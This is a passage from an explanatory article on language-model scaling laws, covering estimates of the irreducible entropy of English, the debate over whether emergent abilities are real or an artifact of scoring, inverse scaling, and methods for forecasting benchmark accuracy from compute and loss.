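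The same crossing appeared in the later work on 8×8 and 16×16 images, where it fits the conjecture poorly. Henighan and colleagues subtracted an estimate of those images' entropy before drawing the lines. The lines still crossed at a positive value, so the crossing was above the estimated entropy.

Henighan and colleagues proposed that the cause was inefficient training. One pass over the data does not bring a model down to the lowest loss the data would allow. Larger models learn more from each token and get closer to that limit, so growth in compute brings both more data and better use of it. Once models learn nearly everything they can from a single pass, the second gain runs out, and the loss should fall more slowly, following the shallower data law. They said that they did not know for certain, and that a 5% change in the exponent for model size moved the crossing a long way.

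The correction to the best split of compute undercuts the argument further. If data grows as C^0.5, as Hoffmann and colleagues found, a model held back by its data improves as about C^(−0.048). That is almost parallel to the compute law, so the crossing moves far beyond any realistic budget. Nor would overfitting be a problem, since the 2020 rule asks for data to grow only as N^0.74. (The comparison is rough, because the compute law came from the same runs as the faulty split.)

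Developers have reached the scale of the predicted crossing. GPT-3 took about 3,600 petaflop-days to train and Chinchilla about 6,800. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, 15 times the amount at the predicted crossing.

The correction also casts doubt on a result from the study of images and video. Henighan and colleagues found that the best model size grew as about C^0.7 in every domain, much like the 2020 figure for text, and took this as a sign of a universal pattern. But they too left embedding parameters out of the count and gave every model the same warm-up of 3,000 updates. Porian and colleagues later showed that both choices inflate the exponent for text, so the agreement between domains may come partly from the shared method.

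### How unpredictable is text?

The first published floor in the Chinchilla formula was 1.69 nats per token. Its closeness to the 1.7 at the crossing does not confirm that figure, because the two studies used different text and different tokenizers.

Two models that give a passage exactly the same probability can have different losses per token if their tokenizers differ. If one model's tokenizer averages four characters per token and its loss is 3.0 nats per token, a model whose tokenizer averages three characters per token would have a loss of 2.25 on the same passage. *LLMZip* (2023), a study of text compression, corrects for this by dividing the loss per token by the average number of characters per token. Dividing again by ln 2 converts nats to bits. Kaplan and colleagues' tokens averaged 4.3 characters, so 1.7 nats per token is about 0.57 bits per character. This conversion cannot correct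 the estimate of 1.69, which Epoch AI's replication raised to 1.82.

Measuring the entropy directly is difficult because a text records only the word its writer chose. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) points out that a collection of text is not enough to separate entropy from a model's excess loss. Separating them would require asking people what else could have come next.

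Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated the entropy of English by having people guess the next letter of a passage. He arrived at about 1 bit per character. *LLMZip* quotes a later estimate of 1.3 bits by Cover and King.

Researchers can now run the same game with language models on far more text. A model's average loss is an upper bound on the entropy of the text. In *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026) ran Llama-3.3-70B on 925 stories from Reddit and measured a loss of 2.56 nats per token. At three to four characters per token, this is 0.9 to 1.2 bits per character, which they consider consistent with Shannon's figure. Children's stories were more predictable than the Reddit stories, and poetry was less predictable.

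Web pages give much lower numbers. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) tested models on pages from an August 2026 crawl, to reduce the chance that the models had trained on them. It measured loss per byte, which for plain English is nearly the same as loss per character.

| Model | Loss on recent web text, nats per byte | In bits |
|---|---|---|
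| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.395 | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | 0.366 | 0.53 |
| GLM-4.5-Base | 0.353 | 0.51 |
| Kimi-K2-Base | 0.340 | 0.49 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base | 0.334 | 0.48 |

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimated the floor by fitting the losses of smaller models from five families, using the same floor for every family. The best fit was 0.317 nats per byte (0.46 bits), with a range of 0.260 to 0.334 nats. At the central estimate, only 5% of the loss of DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base is reducible, compared with 22% at the low end of the range.

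The top of the range is the lowest loss that any model had reached, not a result of the fit. The fit alone allowed floors up to 0.352, which is higher than two of the losses in the table, so it does not locate the floor precisely enough to show how much improvement is left. The researchers use the range to test how sensitive their results are to the floor and do not claim it is a proper confidence interval.

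The floor also depends on how much of the preceding text the model sees. Shannon thought that predictions stopped improving after about 100 characters. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) gave four language models progressively longer stretches of text and found that the loss per character on web pages was still falling at around 10,000 characters. It was falling on Wikipedia too, but seemed to level off on poems. They note that the web results are compatible with an entropy that eventually shrinks to zero, though the decline is much slower than measurements on short passages had suggested.

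The decline in loss with longer context probably doesn't depend on the kind of network. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) found that it followed the same curve in different classes of model, and concluded that it is a property of the text. A model limited to 1,024 tokens of context, as in the 2020 study, therefore has a higher floor than one whose context can hold a whole chapter. The irreducible loss for English depends on the kind of text and the length of context.

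### Gains close to the floor

Kaplan and colleagues suggested a thought experiment in which a string of random tokens is added to every training text, raising the loss by a constant that no model can remove. Scaling would reduce the loss by as much as before, but the reduction would be a smaller fraction of the total. The gap between a model's loss and the lowest loss any model could reach would then be a more meaningful measure, and even a small decrease in that gap might greatly improve what the model can do.

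Henighan and colleagues tested something like this on images. They took models trained to predict the pixels of 32×32 web images and fine-tuned them to classify photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled pictures, shrunk to the same size. They replaced each model's last layer with a new classifier and fine-tuned every parameter. For comparison, they trained identical networks on the classification task from scratch.

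Above about 10 million parameters, the pixel-prediction loss was already close to its floor and falling slowly, but the fine-tuned models kept improving. Their error rate and classification loss both followed a power law in model size, with no sign of levelling off. Networks trained from scratch overfitted as they grew, and the smallest pretrained models gained almost nothing from their training on pixels.

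Henighan and colleagues concluded that much of the important information about an image lies in "the 'last few bits'" above the floor. Their fit suggests that the models were further from the floor than the curve made them look. Going from 10 million to 100 million parameters lowers the fitted loss from 2.41 to 2.36 nats per token, or about 2%. But a 32×32 image has 3,072 tokens, so this is about 170 nats per image, and the larger model is still about 480 nats per image above the floor. They also mention a second explanation, that learning to predict pixels protects a large network against overfitting when it later trains on the labels.

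A model can therefore improve substantially on a task that people care about even when its loss curve is nearly flat. The evidence comes from small images and one classification task, with fine-tuning on labeled examples. It makes a similar effect in text plausible but doesn't establish it, and a direct test would be difficult because nobody knows how low the loss on text can go.

### Harder mathematics problems

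Tests often contain problems unlike anything in the training data, and a bigger network might be better at handling them than its training loss suggests. The mathematics experiments were a good way to check this because the program that generated the problems had an adjustable difficulty level. The models were trained on levels 3 to 10 and tested on levels 1 to 19.

Bigger models did better at every level, including the levels beyond their training. But when Henighan and colleagues compared models of different sizes at equal training loss, the models did about equally well on each level of the test, so size helped only by lowering the training loss. The same was true of models trained on web images and tested on predicting the pixels of ImageNet pictures. Size affected their loss on ImageNet only through how well they predicted the web images.

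So the training loss is a good guide to performance on harder problems of the same general kind, whatever the size of the model. Adding parameters does not improve generalization beyond what the lower training loss would predict. However, these models had to answer immediately after the question, so the result does not cover systems that use test-time compute to work through a problem first.

Two types of probability problem did not fit the pattern, and Henighan and colleagues left them out of the main trends. On these problems, some larger models had a worse loss than smaller ones but answered more questions correctly. This can happen when a model is right more often but gives the correct answer a very low probability whenever it is wrong. Each such mistake adds a lot to the average loss but counts as only one wrong answer in the accuracy score.

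## Why steady gains in loss can give abrupt gains in accuracy

On some tasks, loss falls steadily as models grow, while accuracy hardly changes for a long time and then rises quickly. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues wrote that smooth gains in loss might hide what look like qualitative changes in capability, just as a smooth curve of economic growth doesn't show the inventions behind it. They also left open whether lower loss would improve results on language tasks at all.

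### Arithmetic and facts in GPT-3

GPT-3 came in eight sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. On some tasks, accuracy rose about as steadily as the loss fell. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gives the question-answering benchmarks TriviaQA and PIQA as examples of smooth, predictable curves.

In arithmetic, by contrast, Brown and colleagues found a large jump in accuracy between the model with 13 billion parameters and the one with 175 billion. The largest model was reliable on two-digit sums, usually right on three-digit sums, and right on a significant fraction of four- and five-digit sums.

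Henighan and colleagues recorded the probabilities that GPT-3 models of different sizes gave to possible answers to two simple questions. For "What is 6 times 4?", the smallest models gave more weight to small numbers close to those in the question. Somewhat larger models gave more weight to multiples of 4 and 6, and the largest gave 24 a high probability. When asked to name the first or second president of the United States, tiny models gave the correct name almost no probability. Larger models put most of their probability on George Washington in both cases, and only the largest got both right.

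On both questions, the loss on the correct answer fell smoothly as model size increased, although the models' preferred answers went through what Henighan and colleagues call "phases of learning". They chose the two questions as illustrations, so the result is little evidence of how common such phases are.

### The claim of emergent abilities

Wei and colleagues collected dozens of cases like GPT-3's arithmetic and called them emergent abilities, which they defined as abilities that smaller models lack and larger models have. Accuracy stays near chance over a wide range of model sizes and then rises well above it, so extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted the rise.

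"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" plots accuracy against training compute for an arithmetic task in BIG-bench, a collection of over 200 tasks. The arithmetic task covers three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. The accuracy of GPT-3 models stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then rose sharply at 2 × 10²² operations, with a model of 13 billion parameters. The accuracy of LaMDA, a family of Google models, rose at about 10²³ operations, with a model of 68 billion parameters.

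Another curve shows scores on MMLU, the multiple-choice test of academic subjects. GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla models trained with about 10²² operations or fewer did no better than guessing, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ did much better. But the Gopher models that Wei and colleagues plotted jump from 7.1 billion parameters to 280 billion, so scores could have climbed gradually over that 40-fold range without the curve showing it.

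Two members of Wei's team also sorted 210 BIG-bench tasks by the shape of their curves. They judged 67 to be emergent, 58 to improve smoothly and 45 to be flat, with every model near chance. The other 40 fitted none of these groups, often because the results were too noisy. The sorting took some judgment, as Wei and colleagues acknowledge. For example, they classed a task about the periodic table as smooth, but a later critique cites it as a published emergent ability. They found no clear pattern in which tasks were emergent, and mathematics had a relatively low share of them.

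Accuracy that stays flat as models grow can still rise at a larger scale. On Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance with one example in the prompt. Brown and colleagues suggested that the cause might be the model's design, since it processes text only from left to right. But PaLM, a Google model of the same general design, scored above chance once it had 540 billion parameters and about eight times GPT-3's compute.

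### How a scoring rule can make a jump

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo proposed another explanation in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They argued that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers, and that the models had been improving smoothly.

Suppose an answer is 10 tokens long and is scored by exact match, so all 10 tokens have to be right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, and errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

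| Chance of getting each token right | Loss per token, nats | Expected wrong tokens out of 10 | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1.20 | 7 | 0.0006% |
| 0.70 | 0.36 | 3 | 3% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.3 | 74% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 90% |

Each row has roughly a third of the loss of the row above it, so under a power law these could be five models, each larger than the last by the same factor. Their exact-match scores go from nothing to 90%, with most of the rise in two steps. Longer answers make the rise start later. (Errors in real answers are not independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues note, but their curves still look much like the published ones.)

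A small test makes the rise in accuracy look even more abrupt. If a model gets each token right with probability 0.5, its exact-match accuracy on ten-token answers is about 1 in 1,000, and it will score zero on a 100-question test about nine times out of ten. The model then seems unable to do the task, even though it gets half the tokens right.

This explanation works only if the loss on the answers falls much faster than the loss on ordinary text. Under the 2020 law for model size, raising accuracy from 3% to 35% in the table would take about nine million times as many parameters. But the answer to a sum has no irreducible loss, so a better comparison is the reducible loss on text. In the corrected Chinchilla formula, the part of that loss due to model size falls with an exponent of about 0.35, so the same gain would take about 33 times as many parameters, which is within the range of sizes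 in a single family of models.

On a multiple-choice question, the score depends only on which option the model gives the highest probability. If the most likely wrong option has a probability of 0.35, raising the correct one from 0.30 to 0.34 doesn't change the score, but raising it to 0.36 gives full marks. Each question therefore flips abruptly from wrong to right. The average over a whole benchmark can still rise gradually, because easy questions may flip in small models and hard ones in large models. It jumps only if many questions flip at about the same model size.

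### Testing the explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their idea on the four GPT-3 models then available to the public, which had 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in the prompt. Under exact match, they showed the familiar jump in accuracy when the answer had four or five digits. Schaeffer and colleagues then scored the same outputs by edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to reach the correct answer, and found that the models improved smoothly.

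They also generated more test questions, enough to measure very low scores. Even under exact match, every model scored above chance, and accuracy fell as answers got longer, roughly as the formula predicts. This is good evidence that the small models' scores of zero on these tasks came partly from small tests. The evidence that accuracy rises smoothly with model size is weaker, because there were only four models and the largest has 26 times as many parameters as the next.

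The emergent abilities reported on BIG-bench also fit this explanation. Over 92% of them appeared under two of the benchmark's 39 preferred scoring rules, multiple choice and exact match. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that this doesn't just reflect how common those two rules are, because BIG-bench often scores a task in several ways and the jumps don't appear under the others. They add that with so many combinations of task, scoring rule and model family, some would show a jump by chance.

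They also created jumps on purpose. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct images, a task on which nobody had reported emergence. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when they counted only the images whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" rescored LaMDA's answers to multiple-choice questions with the Brier score. For a question with two options, this is the squared difference between 1 and the probability the model gave the correct option, so lower is better. With this score, LaMDA's abrupt gains with scale disappeared.

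This last result is weaker than it looks, because the Brier score can improve without any progress on the task. Suppose a model knows nothing about the questions but is always confident, giving the correct option a probability of 0.9 half the time and 0.1 the other half. Its accuracy is 50% and its average Brier score is 0.41. If it always gave 0.5 instead, its accuracy would still be 50%, but its Brier score would improve to 0.25.

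Wei and colleagues had already seen something like this in LaMDA on three multiple-choice tasks. As the models grew, their probabilities became less extreme, and the loss improved on both the correct and incorrect options. The two losses separated only at a certain size, and accuracy rose at that same size. Some of the smooth improvement under the Brier score may therefore have come from the models becoming less overconfident.

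### Jumps that remain under graded scores

Wei and colleagues considered the scoring rule a year before the critique. On three BIG-bench tasks where the model writes its own answer, they tried every score the benchmark offered, including several that give partial credit, and all three jumps remained. The loss on the answers improved even while accuracy was flat, but on the three written-answer tasks whose loss they plotted, it also improved faster at the jump. They concluded that the scoring rule was at best part of the explanation. Schaeffer and colleagues partly answer this by showing that two common partial-credit scores, BLEU and ROUGE, also rise sharply when per-token errors fall a little.

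Plotting accuracy against loss avoids some of these difficulties. Model size is a poor guide to when an ability will appear, because training matters too. On 14 BIG-bench tasks, a 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM did better than chance while GPT-3 and LaMDA did not, though both were more than twice its size and GPT-3 had used slightly more compute. Wei and colleagues suggest that better data and changes in design may have made the difference. The way a model answers also matters. Fine-tuning LaMDA to write out its intermediate steps helped with eight-digit addition once models reached just 40 million parameters.

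Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared models at equal loss in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained three models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text. They saved a copy of each model about every 43 billion tokens and tested the copies on 12 benchmarks. Copies with the same training loss got about the same scores, whatever their size.

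On eight of the benchmarks, including tests of trivia, reading comprehension and common-sense reasoning, accuracy improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, accuracy stayed at the level of random guessing until the loss reached about 2.2, and then climbed. Those four were MMLU; C-Eval, a similar exam benchmark in Chinese; GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems; and a Chinese translation of GSM8K.

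Du and colleagues then rescored MMLU and C-Eval by the average probability the model gave to the correct option. Unlike the Brier score, this average doesn't improve just because a model becomes less confident in its guesses (in the example above, it is 0.5 both times). It also stayed at chance until the loss fell to the same threshold, so counting only the top choice cannot be what caused the flat stretch.

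The question format is also an unlikely reason, because the reading test RACE uses the same format, multiple choice with solved examples in the prompt, and scores on it rose from the start. Du and colleagues suspect that the results differ because MMLU is harder. RACE supplies an article containing the information needed to answer, whereas MMLU requires knowledge the model must already have.

This is the best evidence that some abilities really do start late, but above the threshold, scores climbed gradually. Schaeffer and colleagues had defined emergence as both sharp and unpredictable, and the rise on MMLU was unpredictable but not sharp. That unpredictability is still a serious problem for forecasting. Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models, each on up to 500 billion tokens, and all of them stayed close to random guessing on the four hard benchmarks, so those results alone gave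 no sign of the coming rise. The figure of 2.2 also doesn't carry over to other models, since it depends on the training text and the tokenizer.

Some tasks also require a minimum model size. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a Transformer can solve at a given difficulty only if it has enough layers. The paper presents this as a strong counterargument to the idea that emergence is a mirage. The result shows that a real threshold is possible, which Schaeffer and colleagues never denied. But the problem is a constructed one, and it remains unclear how many of the jumps on ordinary benchmarks have such a cause.

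Researchers have continued to study what changes inside a model during these jumps. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) uses continuous measures, as critics advised, and still reports discontinuous behavior. In 2026, the textbook-style account in *Agentic Large Language Models* still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

The exact-match jump in arithmetic is therefore largely a product of scoring, at least for the GPT-3 models that Schaeffer and colleagues tested, but the late start on MMLU is not. For many other tasks, nobody has tested carefully enough to tell whether scoring is the main cause.

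### Why the jump still matters to users

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, raises the question of whether an ability should still count as emergent if it jumps under an all-or-nothing score but rises smoothly under a finer one. The all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters to someone using the model, because a bank balance with one wrong digit is wrong and a program with one wrong token may not run. Going from 0.90 to 0.97 per token in the table cuts wrong answers from 65 in 100 to 26, which could decide whether the model is worth using.

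The effect is greater for long tasks. If a job has 100 steps and every one has to succeed, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 37% of jobs. At 99.9% it finishes 90%. A test of single steps would show a gain of less than one percentage point.

In other settings, partial credit is closer to what people want. A translation with one awkward word or a summary that misses a minor point is still useful. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the best scoring method depends on human preferences, and say they know of no studies of whether people's judgments of quality have thresholds.

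Graded scores are more useful than exact match to developers predicting what the next model will do, because they can show progress while exact match is still at zero, and statistical forecasts of accuracy can build on them. Schaeffer and colleagues note that emergence matters for safety because a larger model might acquire a dangerous capability without warning. If the capability depends on many small steps, a graded score could provide some warning.

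### When bigger models do worse

On some tasks, accuracy falls as models grow, a pattern known as inverse scaling. The Inverse Scaling Prize was a contest to find such tasks. Wei and colleagues sorted the 210 tasks in BIG-bench and found that performance got worse with scale on 5 of them. Four of these measured social bias, and the other was about recommending movies.

TruthfulQA tests whether a model answers questions truthfully when many people believe something false. Larger GPT-3 models were more likely than smaller ones to repeat the falsehoods. If many web pages contain the same mistake, a model that predicts web text better will give that mistake a higher probability, so its loss can improve while its answers get worse. TruthfulQA also selected questions that GPT-3 models tended to get wrong, so the decline may be less general than it looks.

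The decline did not appear in every family of models. On a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, small Gopher models did no better than chance, but the 280-billion-parameter model scored more than 20 percentage points above chance.

In U-shaped scaling, accuracy falls and then recovers as models get larger. The question about the second president of the United States shows how this could happen. Suppose a test offered only two options, George Washington and John Adams. Tiny models, which gave neither name much probability, would be close to guessing. Middle-sized models had learned that the question was about an American president but not that "second" changed the answer, so their extra knowledge would lead them to pick Washington and do worse than chance. The largest models would take "second" into account and pick Adams.

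The effect of a training method can similarly reverse as models grow. Wei and colleagues describe an experiment in which fine-tuning on tasks phrased as instructions lowered scores on unseen tasks for models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, but raised them for a model trained with about 10²³ operations. A developer who tried the method only on the smaller models would have had good reason to abandon it.

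## How well benchmark scores can be forecast

Developers want to predict a model's benchmark scores before paying for a large training run. Scaling laws for loss only partly help, because the same drop in loss on web text can mean a large gain on one benchmark and none on another. Most forecasts therefore use an intermediate quantity that changes smoothly with compute and is more closely related to the benchmark.

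### From compute to loss to accuracy

The usual method has two steps. The forecaster trains a series of small models, measures each one's loss on the benchmark's correct answers (the task loss), and fits a trend that gives the task loss at a larger training budget. The second step turns task loss into accuracy with an S-shaped curve, called a sigmoid:

accuracy = b + a / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

L is the task loss. A model with a very high task loss scores b, which is usually the chance level, and no model can score above b + a. L₀ is the loss at which accuracy is halfway between b and b + a, and k sets how steep the curve is there.

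Suppose a four-option test has b = 0.25, a = 0.70, k = 8 and L₀ = 0.8, and every tenfold increase in compute lowers the task loss by 0.15 nats.

| Training compute, operations | Task loss, nats | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 1.20 | 27.7% |
| 10²² | 1.05 | 33.3% |
| 10²³ | 0.90 | 46.7% |
| 10²⁴ | 0.75 | 66.9% |
| 10²⁵ | 0.60 | 83.2% |
| 10²⁶ | 0.45 | 91.0% |

The loss falls by the same amount each time, but accuracy rises by about 6 points in the first step, 20 in the middle and 8 in the last. A straight line through the first two scores would put the last score at 56%. An early forecast for the mathematics benchmark MATH was wrong because it extended a slow trend in this way.

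An error in the predicted loss affects the accuracy forecast most in the middle of the curve. If the task loss at 10²⁴ operations turned out to be 0.80, accuracy would be 60%, about 7 points below the forecast. The same error at 10²⁶ operations would lower accuracy by less than 2 points.

The second step also has a weakness, because small models' scores cover only the bottom of the curve. A different sigmoid, which levels off at 60%, passes exactly through the first two points in the table and gives 59% at 10²⁶ operations. The forecaster could not tell from those two measurements which curve is right.

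### The forecasts for Llama 3 and GPT-4

Meta used the two-step method before training its largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta trained models of 40 million to 16 billion parameters with up to 10²² operations. It fitted a linear trend to their task loss on ARC Challenge, a benchmark of school science questions. To fit the sigmoid, Meta added the older Llama 2 models, which had used more training compute than these models and so showed more of the curve. This assumed that the same task loss means the same accuracy in both families, although Llama 2 had a different tokenizer and different training data.

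The large model used 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, 3,800 times as many as the biggest run in the first step. Meta reports that the forecast "only slightly underestimates" the final score. The extrapolation is long, but Meta showed the result for only one benchmark, which is weak evidence of how often the method works.

OpenAI made a forecast for GPT-4 on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) explains that the company registered its predictions before training finished, which removes the temptation to adjust the method until it matches the result. The forecast concerned the pass rate, the share of a model's attempts at a problem that succeed. OpenAI fitted a power law to the average logarithm of the pass rate:

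−(average of ln pass rate) = A × C^(−α)

C is the training compute. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) report that the extrapolation is about a thousandfold in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*.

Taking the logarithm of the pass rate makes progress visible in weak models. Going from one success in 1,000 attempts to one in 100 adds less than a point to the pass rate, but on a logarithmic scale the gain is as large as going from one in ten to always succeeding. Zero has no logarithm, so the method cannot include problems that the small models never solve. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The report charts the third-easiest group and calls the predictions very accurate for problems of this kind.

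The predicted quantity, the average logarithm of the pass rate, also differs from the average pass rate that developers publish. If a model solves one problem in 90% of attempts and another in 10%, its average pass rate is 50%, but the average logarithm corresponds to a pass rate of 30%. An accurate forecast of the average logarithm is therefore not enough to calculate the published score.

*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) notes that researchers have studied forecasts for written answers much less than forecasts for multiple choice. It proposes three ways to predict the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. One uses training compute, another uses model size and the number of training tokens, and the last uses the probability a model assigns to reference solutions.

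### Forecasts from other developers' models

Training a series of small models is expensive, and many families of published models have only a few members, so some researchers have looked for forecasting methods that require them to do less training. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) describes two of these. Owen (2024) fitted a sigmoid that predicts accuracy from the logarithm of compute, without using the loss.

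Compute is an unreliable guide to scores across model families, though, as PaLM's lead over GPT-3 on some BIG-bench tasks showed. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) instead placed public models on a scale of general capability inferred from their scores on several benchmarks. A model trained on better data then ranks higher than its compute alone would suggest, and a forecaster can relate its position on the scale to its score on a new task.

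Patel and colleagues point out that such methods need either a family of models at several scales or many models with meaningful scores. A new, very difficult benchmark has neither at first, because nearly every model fails it.

### Wrong options on multiple-choice tests

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions is hard to forecast, even though the probability of the correct answer can be measured in a tiny model, because accuracy also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. Suppose a small model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.10 and the most likely wrong answer 0.08. A larger model, which has learned more about what an answer to such a question looks like, gives them 0.20 and 0.24. The task loss has fallen from 2.3 nats to 1.6, but the larger model gets the question wrong and the small model gets it right.

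In a later paper, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer and colleagues argued that forecasting accuracy exactly requires predicting how each question's probability is divided among all its options. Over a whole benchmark, some questions flip from right to wrong while others flip the other way, so the sigmoid can still fit well. It fails when one kind of wrong answer gains probability on most of the questions at once.

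*Agentic Large Language Models* describes Hindsight Neglect, a task on which this may have happened. The model must judge whether a bet was worth taking, given its expected value. The prompt contains solved examples that are correct but misleading, and the question describes a bet whose outcome doesn't match its expected value, such as a good bet that lost. Small models score about 50%, but accuracy falls below chance at around 10²² training operations. Extending that curve would have predicted a very poor score for GPT-4, but the *GPT-4 Technical Report* shows that GPT-4 reversed the trend.

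### How often the trend is regular

A few successful forecasts could reflect lucky choices of benchmark. To check how common regular trends are, *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examines the 46 tasks of an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues, who trained models of different sizes on several collections of web text.

They tested the formula accuracy = b + a × e^(cL), where L is the validation loss, the loss on a fixed sample of ordinary text. If the formula holds, the scores plotted against e^(cL) lie on a straight line, and extending the line gives a forecast.

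Only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%) followed such a line closely. On the other 28, accuracy fell as the loss improved, rose and fell, was too noisy to show a clear curve, showed no trend, or stayed low and then rose steeply. The tasks included well-known benchmarks such as BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, and HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most sensible continuation of a description.

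The 39% is the share of tasks that fit one particular formula, so the other 61% are not necessarily unpredictable. Lourie and colleagues say that a sigmoid describes the steeply rising curves better. A sigmoid is hard to extrapolate from its flat part, as the example above showed, but a forecaster could do it with a few models whose scores fall on the slope. Weak models and small tests may also cause some of the irregularity, though knowing this is little help to a forecaster who has only weak models.

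Lourie and colleagues then compared models trained on two web collections, C4 and RedPajama, while changing the text used to measure validation loss. On CoQA, a benchmark of questions asked in conversation, the RedPajama models reached good scores at a higher loss than the C4 models when the loss was measured on C4 text. When it was measured on code in 100 programming languages, the C4 models seemed to be ahead. On HellaSwag, the two groups followed the same curve when the loss was measured on C4 text, but the C4 models looked much better when it was measured on code.

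The two comparisons used the same models and the same answers, and differed only in the loss plotted on the horizontal axis. A model that has seen little code has a high loss on code, so if its reading comprehension is good anyway, its score will look impressive for that loss. There is no obviously correct text for measuring loss, so two careful researchers could reach opposite conclusions about which training data is better.

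Small differences in how researchers set up a test can also affect whether its scores follow a trend. Ten of the tasks also appeared in a second study, by Magnusson and colleagues, and Lourie and colleagues plotted both sets of results against loss on C4. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy followed a clean trend in the second study but rose and fell in the first. The first study had offered fewer answer choices, among other differences in the prompts and the models. On BoolQ, the second study showed no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. Lourie and colleagues left another benchmark, SIQA, out of their analysis because the testing software's answer key for it had contained errors.

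All of this evidence comes from two research projects, and Lourie and colleagues accept that better measurement might remove some of the problems. Four later papers tried to improve the measurement.

### Predicting accuracy straight from compute

Krajewski and colleagues, at Apple, suspected that the two-step method was part of the trouble, because an error in the predicted loss passes into the predicted accuracy and can grow there. They fitted accuracy to compute in one step:

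−ln Q = A / C^α

Q is accuracy adjusted for guessing, so that random guessing scores 0 and a perfect score is 1. C is compute, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. The formula closely resembles OpenAI's for HumanEval, except that it takes the logarithm of the average score rather than the average of the logarithms.

With α = 0.2, ten times the compute would raise an adjusted benchmark score of 5% to 15%, and further tenfold increases would raise it to 30%, 47%, 62% and 74%. The curve is S-shaped like a sigmoid but has only two constants to fit.

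Krajewski and colleagues trained 130 models with up to 17 billion parameters and tested them on 12 benchmarks, including science questions, trivia, mathematics word problems and programming. The main forecasts used only models trained on 20 tokens per parameter. They fitted the formula to runs with up to 6 × 10²¹ operations and predicted the scores of runs up to 6.7 times as large.

| Method | Average error on the larger runs, percentage points |
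|---|---|
| Direct power law | 1.5 |
| Direct curve with a bend | 2.0 |
| Two steps, straight line from loss to accuracy | 4.4 |
| Two steps, sigmoid from loss to accuracy | 4.7 |

(A separate breakdown by benchmark in the same paper gives the power law an average error of 2.0 points. Its largest error there is 5.6 points, on the word problems of GSM8K, and its smallest is 0.5, on a set of science questions.)

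The curve with a bend fitted the smaller runs more closely than the plain power law did, but its forecasts were worse. A close fit within the measured range is therefore weak evidence that a curve will extrapolate well.

The comparison is slightly unfair to the two-step method. Krajewski and colleagues fitted both steps to their own small runs, whereas Meta used older and larger models to fit the upper part of the sigmoid. Krajewski's team also extrapolated by a factor of only 6.7, compared with Meta's 3,800.

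To cover other ratios of tokens to parameters, the team adapted the Chinchilla formula and wrote −ln Q = A / N^α + B / D^β for N parameters and D tokens. The average error was 1.8 points on held-out runs, which either had more compute than those in the fit or had 160 tokens per parameter, the highest ratio in the study. The formula has no constant for an irreducible part because the researchers assumed that a model with unlimited compute would answer everything correctly. Real benchmarks contain questions with wrong or ambiguous answers, so the paper also gives a version with a lower ceiling.

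They extended the method to repeated attempts on HumanEval. On logarithmic scales, −ln Q fell along a nearly straight line as the number of attempts grew, and the line was steeper for models with more training compute. A formula based on the number of attempts and training compute had an average error of 2.8 points when it predicted results for larger models and more attempts than those used to fit it.

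The method still needs small models that can do some of the task. Krajewski and colleagues excluded every run that scored less than 5 points above chance because these scores were too noisy. They found that forecasts became reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which varied by benchmark. Models trained only on C4 stayed at chance on mathematics and code, and the researchers could fit the formula to only eight of the benchmarks.

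### Predicting the rest of a training run

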